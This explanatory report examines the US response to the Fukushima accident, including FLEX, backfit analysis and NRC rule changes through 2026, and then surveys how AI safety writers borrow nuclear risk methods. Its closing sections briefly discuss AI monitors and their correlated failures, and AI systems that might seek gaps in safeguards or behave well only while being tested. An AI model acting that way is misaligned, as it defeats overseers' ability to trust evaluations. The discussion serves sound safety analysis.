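Multiplying every NRC estimate by 33 would be a mistake. Half of the $200 billion is the cost of replacing power after Japan shut down virtually all its reactors, which another government might not do. Without that cost, the ratio falls to about 17. The Japanese figure also comes from one accident with three meltdowns, whereas the NRC averaged its estimate over different weather conditions at one American site. The factor also would not apply equally to every upgrade. Filtered vents do not prevent a meltdown, so they would save little of the cost of cleaning up the reactors, and a country might still shut down its other plants. The committee did not review the NRC's analysis in depth, and offered the comparison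 only to show how sensitive the results are to the assumptions.

The comparison does show that the NRC left out some large costs. Besides the effect on other plants, the committee listed anxiety and depression among the people affected, and loss of trust in government. Lochbaum agreed, and argued that these omissions bias the NRC towards doing nothing. The agency was already revising its guidance on estimating economic consequences.

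The NRC did not decide on the vents by calculation alone, however. In their regulatory analysis, NRC staff recommended filtered vents as "cost-justified", although the costs exceeded the benefits in the figures the committee reports. The staff had apparently given weight to benefits that had no dollar value assigned. In 2013, the commissioners ordered vents that would work in a severe accident but did not require filters. The NRC later listed that order among those it had justified partly on qualitative grounds. Such judgment can correct for costs that are missing from a calculation, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

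### Preparing to improvise

Because no assessment will be complete, the other half of the committee's advice was to prepare for accidents that nobody has planned for. In Finding 5.1, the committee welcomed the steps the industry and the NRC had already taken. The largest was FLEX, the industry's programme of installed and portable equipment for coping with a long loss of power. It was a response to a 2012 NRC order that every plant be able to cope indefinitely without its permanent power sources. Plants keep portable pumps and generators on site and can call for more from shared regional centres.

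The committee considered it too early to judge FLEX as a whole, but it pointed out several gaps. Neither the NRC's order nor FLEX specifically required plants to protect their batteries and the circuits that distribute battery power. Peach Bottom's basic plan assumed that these would survive. The committee estimated that operators with neither AC nor DC power have a few hours at most to restore cooling. That may not be enough time to install replacements, even if they are on site. FLEX did include some protection against the loss of DC power, since it required plants to be able to run one cooling system, read certain instruments and lower the reactor's pressure without it.

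FLEX also concentrated on preventing core damage. If the core starts to melt anyway, radiation may keep workers away from the places where they need to connect the hoses and cables.

Portable pumps, like the fire engines at Daiichi, need low pressure in the reactor, while the pumps that run on the reactor's own steam stop working if the pressure falls too far. An operator who releases steam too early can lose the steam-driven pumps before the portable ones are ready. Revised industry guidelines therefore tell crews at many boiling water reactors to lower the pressure to about 200 pounds per square inch (about 14 times atmospheric pressure) in a long blackout, and to stop if going lower would disable the system cooling the core.

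Plants need enough people to use their equipment, and Daiichi had too few staff for an accident that lasted days and involved several reactors. The committee advised American plants to check whether they could cope with a similar accident if damaged roads kept help from arriving. It noted that the regional centres could add to the workload, because plant staff have to arrange and receive the deliveries.

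Training had a similar gap. American simulators could not model a damaged core, so operators practised severe accidents only in tabletop exercises. Operators also had three sets of emergency instructions, for ordinary emergencies, core damage and large fires or explosions, and the committee wanted plants to integrate them. The NRC's advisory committee had found that following several procedures at once was difficult in real fires, and that some fire procedures included switching off equipment that other instructions might rely on.

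The committee proposed teaching staff general skills to prepare them for ad hoc responses, which by definition nobody has trained for. Staff should learn how all the equipment in the plant works, including equipment with no formal safety role, and practise reasoning from missing or conflicting readings. The committee still preferred good procedures and computer aids where possible, because people under stress make mistakes. It suggested using laptops with long-lasting batteries to run software that could estimate the state of a reactor when the gauges had failed.

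The accident only partly supports this advice. Improvisation saved Fukushima Daini, where some power remained, but failed at Daiichi. The committee thought it "not at all clear" that American operators in the same position as those at Daiichi could have prevented core damage, even with the extra equipment US plants had acquired after the September 2001 attacks.

### Outside the plant

Japan was known for its preparation for natural disasters, but the earthquake and tsunami affected 20 prefectures and overwhelmed its nuclear emergency plans. The National Research Council committee found that officials lacked reliable information about the plant and had to improvise. They poorly coordinated the evacuation of elderly and sick people and the distribution of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. Changing radiation standards added to the public's distrust.

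The committee did not have time to examine American preparedness in depth. It asked the industry and emergency services to test their plans against a long accident during a regional disaster, with power and communications down. It also asked them to reconsider the balance between evacuation and sheltering indoors, especially for children, old people and the sick. Evacuation can itself kill, as it did some hospital patients near Daiichi.

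American plants must have detailed emergency plans for a 10-mile zone around them. As The Christian Science Monitor reported, people nearly 19 miles from Daiichi needed protection, and the committee wrote that the American zone might "prove inadequate" in a similar accident, though it did not propose another distance.

### Critics and the industry's reply

One of Lochbaum's main complaints was that the committee was reluctant to commit itself. He thought it should have judged FLEX, the industry's main response to the accident, even though the work was unfinished. He also objected that its instructions banned nontechnical value judgments, because he believed the question of how safe is safe enough has no purely technical answer. The backfit calculation supports him, since someone has to put a value on a loss of public trust before adding it to the costs. But the committee was not free to choose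 its task.

Lochbaum also saw American parallels to TEPCO's delay. He cited a fault discovered in 2008 just offshore from the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a risk identified in 2006 that a dam failure could flood the Oconee plant in South Carolina. He wanted the NRC to resolve known hazards faster.

Lochbaum argued that federal limits on liability discourage spending on rare disasters. Anthony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that companies had already strengthened backup power and prepared for natural disasters, and that "we cannot let such an accident happen here." Companies had done this through FLEX, but the NRC had ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, so his reply did not address their incentive to spend voluntarily. A better reply would be that an owner also stands to lose the plant itself. The NRC estimated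 that damage on the site would make up about half the cost of an accident at Peach Bottom. On the Fukushima figures, however, cleaning up the site was only about a tenth of the cost, so Lochbaum's argument is still fairly strong.

### What the NRC did next

In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a permanent rule on beyond-design-basis events. The rule kept the 2012 requirements for backup cooling strategies and for gauges in spent fuel pools. The staff had recommended that it also require plants to protect their emergency equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes where these were worse than the original design basis, but the majority removed that provision and left those hazards to plant-by-plant review. Jeff Baran, who dissented, objected that plants could go on preparing for outdated hazards. The commissioners had already decided in 2015 to keep the guidelines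 for managing core damage voluntary.

These decisions fell short of the committee's advice. The committee had criticised the NRC's hazard reviews as one-time efforts limited to floods and earthquakes. The agency's own task force had recommended repeating them every ten years, but the 2019 rule did not require that. Plant-by-plant review can still lead to improvements, but they depend more on the regulator's willingness to insist on them.

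The NRC is now rewriting its rules much more broadly, following President Trump's order of May 2025. In July 2026 it published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would add formal definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. Draft guidance would set thresholds for sorting events into categories, each with a different depth of analysis. Plants could also use PRA results to show that a modification adds too little risk to need the NRC's advance approval.

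This is close to Recommendation 5.3, in which the committee asked the NRC to make more use of modern risk concepts, but the purpose is different. The committee wanted PRA to bring neglected accidents into the rules, while the president ordered the NRC to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", and the agency expects the proposal to save $1.86 billion before discounting. PRA has always served both purposes. The 1995 policy allowed the NRC to use it to remove unnecessary requirements as well as to justify new ones. According to the NRC's history of severe-accident decisions, using PRA to remove requirements made companies more willing to accept the method.

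Clear thresholds could direct effort to the accidents that matter most. But if they depend on estimated frequencies, an event with a very uncertain frequency could be misclassified, which is the error the committee warned about. In 2008 TEPCO could have argued that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima was not a credible risk, and years later Japanese judges still disagreed about whether the assessment on which that scenario was based was credible.

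Other parts of the proposal would rely on estimates of what an accident would cost. The NRC would still prefer sparsely populated sites but would allow reactors in denser areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. All plants could choose performance-based emergency planning, which sets results to achieve instead of detailed requirements, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). In a forum post about the same article, Marlin (2026) wrote that the final rule was expected in December 2026.

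In September, Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) described a second proposal, which would change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, a decision based partly on backfit analysis. The agency also wants to phase out a rule that makes designers of new reactors assess a crash by a large airliner, a beyond-design-basis event, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025).

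Independent review may also change. The National Academies committee described the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as the NRC's source of independent peer review, and wanted more outside review as well. The NRC's February list, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), includes a high-priority item to rescind functions of that advisory committee.

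## How AI safety writers use the report and the accident

The National Research Council committee wrote for the nuclear industry, and AI safety writers have made little direct use of its work. Only one AI safety paper appears to cite the report, and it does so to support a single sentence. Other writers draw on nuclear regulation in general or, less often, on the accident itself.

### The paper that cites the report

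Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide these risks into malicious use, races between developers, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that people cannot control. The chapter on organisations cites the National Academies report to support a list of traits often found in strong safety cultures: commitment from leaders, personal responsibility from everyone, and open discussion of risks without fear of retribution.

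The chapter's main examples are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the Challenger space shuttle and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory, and its argument doesn't use Fukushima. The traits also aren't specific to Fukushima and resemble those in the NRC's 2011 policy statement on safety culture, which the paper cites separately on the value of a questioning attitude. So the citation does not show that AI researchers have taken up the committee's findings on ignored warnings, risk assessment or regulation.

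The chapter includes an invented story that resembles TEPCO's delay, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not draw the comparison. A company's chief risk officer warns that its next AI model could help hackers, and the other executives reply that the existing safeguards work well enough. A hacker then uses the model to attack a bank but fails, and the company fixes the one weakness the hacker used. When the risk officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive answers that no serious harm followed the last warning. Terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. TEPCO also dealt with the small problems, by raising its pumps, and put off the large one. But TEPCO had a calculated wave height that it could compare with the height of its site, while the risk officer has only a limited evaluation and a general worry.

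Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to show that their plans are safe before they start training a model. This is stricter than the committee's Finding 3.1, which requires action when new evidence substantially changes the risk. Under their rule, TEPCO's doubts about the source of the Jogan tsunami would have been a reason to add protection rather than wait. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is safe, so the rule could stop development altogether if applied literally.

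### How common the nuclear comparison is

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last, which Hatz describes as relatively new, is close to the subject of the 2014 report, and the review does not mention Fukushima. It gives no totals for each area, but it names only seven works on domestic safety regulation, compared with ten that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI.

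Some AI papers cite nuclear regulation without discussing any accident in detail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adapts the NRC's definition of defence in depth. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites several NRC documents, including the 1975 Rasmussen Report, an early PRA of nuclear reactors.

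*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the accident to show that one company's failure can damage a whole industry. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for years, and the shutdown accounts for about half of the committee's estimate of the accident's cost. The paper argues that frontier AI companies face a similar risk to their collective reputation.

However, a shared loss doesn't make each company careful, since a careless company bears only part of it. The American nuclear industry relies on its inspection body, INPO, which works closely with the industry's mutual insurer. According to the same paper, INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Self-regulation worked in that case because a regulator could step in. AI companies would need a similar outside threat for the same approach to work.

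### Hearing bad news and preparing for a crisis

TEPCO calculated the danger in 2008 but kept treating the result as a trial calculation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address this kind of failure in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though their nuclear example is Chernobyl. They argue that close-knit teams can come to treat failure as unthinkable, and that commercial pressure makes it harder for safety staff to object. They propose that independent auditors examine confidential information about an AI company's models, security and decisions.

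The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second relies less on what the company tells the auditors, and the proposal recommends that the leading companies adopt it soon. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the two highest levels do not exist yet.

An auditor with this kind of access would probably have found TEPCO's 2008 calculations. It is less clear whether the auditor would have objected, because TEPCO's official wave height followed the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method, the accepted standard at the time. The plant would have passed an audit that only checked compliance. Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they want auditors to choose their own criteria and not only apply the company's.

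They also warn that auditors can become dependent on the companies that pay them, and that overseers without their own experts may approve whatever a company decides. Their evidence comes from finance and aviation. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar weakness because it relied on industry engineers to write its rules.

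Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, examines what happens after prevention fails. AI companies' policies mostly cover tests before release and limits on use, with little on how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together in an emergency. Mengesha cites nuclear safety as one precedent because the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a common scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during a crisis.

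He proposes a public registry of responses to possible disasters. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Mengesha does not discuss the accident, but it shows why such planning matters. A plan for any one reactor at Daiichi could have looked adequate, but three reactors needed the same few fire engines. The plant's written emergency procedures also assumed working gauges and switches, so a registry would help only if organisations practised their plans under conditions that the plans did not assume. Mengesha's proposal includes drills, but it is untested, and he expects companies to resist the registry because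 detailed promises would cost money and limit their freedom to change course.

### Capability thresholds and the design basis

Frontier AI companies manage severe risks through documents called safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, and noted that many of the frameworks' measures were voluntary. Most frameworks focus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI models.

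Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as capabilities beyond which a system seems to pose too much risk. A model might reach one if it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The company promises that it will then strengthen its safeguards, or halt development or release until they are ready.

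Engineers design a nuclear plant mainly around a set of dangers chosen in advance, called its design basis. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical systems, suggest using this method for AI. Developers would define the worst events a system must handle, much as nuclear engineers do with the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be hard to list enough events to cover AI's many uses.

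They also call for resilience to events beyond the design basis, which they divide into known threats that people have dismissed or ignored and threats that nobody has imagined. Daiichi faced both kinds, since TEPCO had put off acting on the tsunami threat and nobody had foreseen the explosion at Unit 4.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which covers a risk only if it meets four criteria. One of them, plausibility, requires an identifiable causal pathway to catastrophe and at least one threat scenario that the company can simulate. The tsunami that TEPCO simulated in 2008 would have passed that test, but the Unit 4 explosion would have failed because nobody had identified the pathway. The rule is therefore less demanding than TEPCO, which wanted settled science, but it offers no protection against surprises.

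The comparison with a design basis is inexact in other ways:

| | Design basis | Capability threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it describes | an event the plant must survive | an ability that calls for more safeguards |
| What happens beyond it | safety functions may fail | the company should strengthen safeguards or stop |
| Who enforces it | a regulator, through the licence | mostly the company itself |

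So a threshold works more like an alarm than a sea wall. It can give useful warning if the company tests for the right ability and acts on the result. AI companies can also revise their lists faster than TEPCO revised its wave height. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and on models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

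Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, which must also include the likely attackers, their targets and the steps that lead to harm. Similarly, an engineer who knows an earthquake's magnitude still has to work out how deep the tsunami will be at the reactor.

The alternative is a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the example of limiting how much an AI system may increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Nuclear regulators already use such limits. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report a US limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A plant where floods alone caused core damage once in 1,000 years would exceed that limit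 tenfold, even if it met its design basis. The main difficulty in applying risk thresholds to AI is estimating the probability.

Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to model systemic risks. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess certain risks named in the code, and they also commit to a process for identifying others. That process matches the first step of Finding 3.1, the search for new hazards. A company could still find a new hazard and then spend years studying it, as TEPCO did.

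A hazard can also come from a wrong assumption about the test. A company might test a model's hacking skills in what it believes is an isolated simulation, and tell the model so. If a configuration error has connected the test to the internet, the model could break into real systems.

Such a case would resemble the flood at Daiichi in that more than one safeguard could fail together. The test would no longer be isolated, and the model might also show less restraint because the company had told it that its targets were not real.

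### Objections to the comparison

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the lessons to carry over. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not need a close likeness. For example, a failed policy can serve as a warning, and learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of using Fukushima as a cautionary tale, but it does less to justify borrowing technical methods such as PRA, which depend on particular kinds of data.

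Frontier AI has no long operating record that could provide those data. In a newsletter on insurance and liability, aashishreddy points out that nuclear insurers had stable reactor designs, physical limits on how reactors could fail, and past incidents to learn from. AI models, by contrast, change quickly, and there is no historical rate for AI catastrophes.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because experience alone cannot establish the frequency of very rare accidents in any industry. If a system runs for *n* years without an accident, its record shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 3/*n* a year. A plant would have to run for about 30,000 years without an accident to show with the same confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 years.

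Nuclear analysts get around this by combining the failure rates of parts, such as pumps and valves, that fail often enough for analysts to measure how often they do. AI developers cannot easily do the same. As Touzet and colleagues explain, an AI model is made by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, rather than by assembling parts that people designed and understand. They recommend structured expert estimates, with the uncertainty stated and regular updates from tests and incidents. Such estimates could help a company decide which dangers to work on first, but they would be a weak basis for claiming that a model met a limit as strict as 1 in 10,000.

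AI's possible failures also have less clear limits than a reactor's. A reactor accident can take many forms, but most of the danger comes from radioactive material escaping from a known place. Mengesha gives examples of AI harms that cross categories, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. Developers of general-purpose models often do not know which products will use them.

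Bloomfield and Rushby's partial answer is that engineers can protect a system they do not fully understand by adding a simple, independent monitor that keeps it within safe limits. A reactor's protection system, for example, works from a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and does not need a detailed picture of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". At Daiichi, however, the operators lost their gauges when the power failed, and they misjudged the two most important cooling systems. An AI monitor would similarly need to keep working when the system it monitors fails, and someone would have to know which measurements indicate danger.

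Redundancy is another safeguard that transfers poorly from hardware to AI. A second pump helps if the first one wears out, but a second copy of an AI model has the same flaws as the first. Even different models may share some flaws. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. If the second monitor misses half the actions the first one misses, both will miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

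But hardware has this problem too, as the 13 diesel generators at Daiichi showed. Ee and colleagues give another example, a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall and the break-up of the aircraft defeated three of them, and a single switch prevented an explosion. The lesson for AI is to use safeguards that work in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this diversity probably improves safety, but warn that engineers find it very hard to show by how much.

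The most serious objection is that an AI system may act on its own. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute highly critical of frontier AI development, argues that AI companies' frameworks fall short of risk assessment in mature fields, where the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. Unlike a tsunami or a reactor, an AI system might look for gaps in its safeguards or behave better during an inspection.

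Nuclear engineers have some experience with intelligent opponents, because they must protect plants against sabotage. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "design basis threats", which are the security counterpart of design-basis events and specify the attackers that a system must withstand. But existing PRAs handled sabotage badly, so AI developers would be borrowing from one of the weaker parts of nuclear risk assessment. Their opponent may also be inside the system they are testing.

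This objection applies less to Finding 3.1 than to PRA, because the finding concerns what people do with evidence of danger. It still assumes that the evidence is reliable. The sand deposits that TEPCO surveyed would have been the same whether or not anyone examined them, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over.
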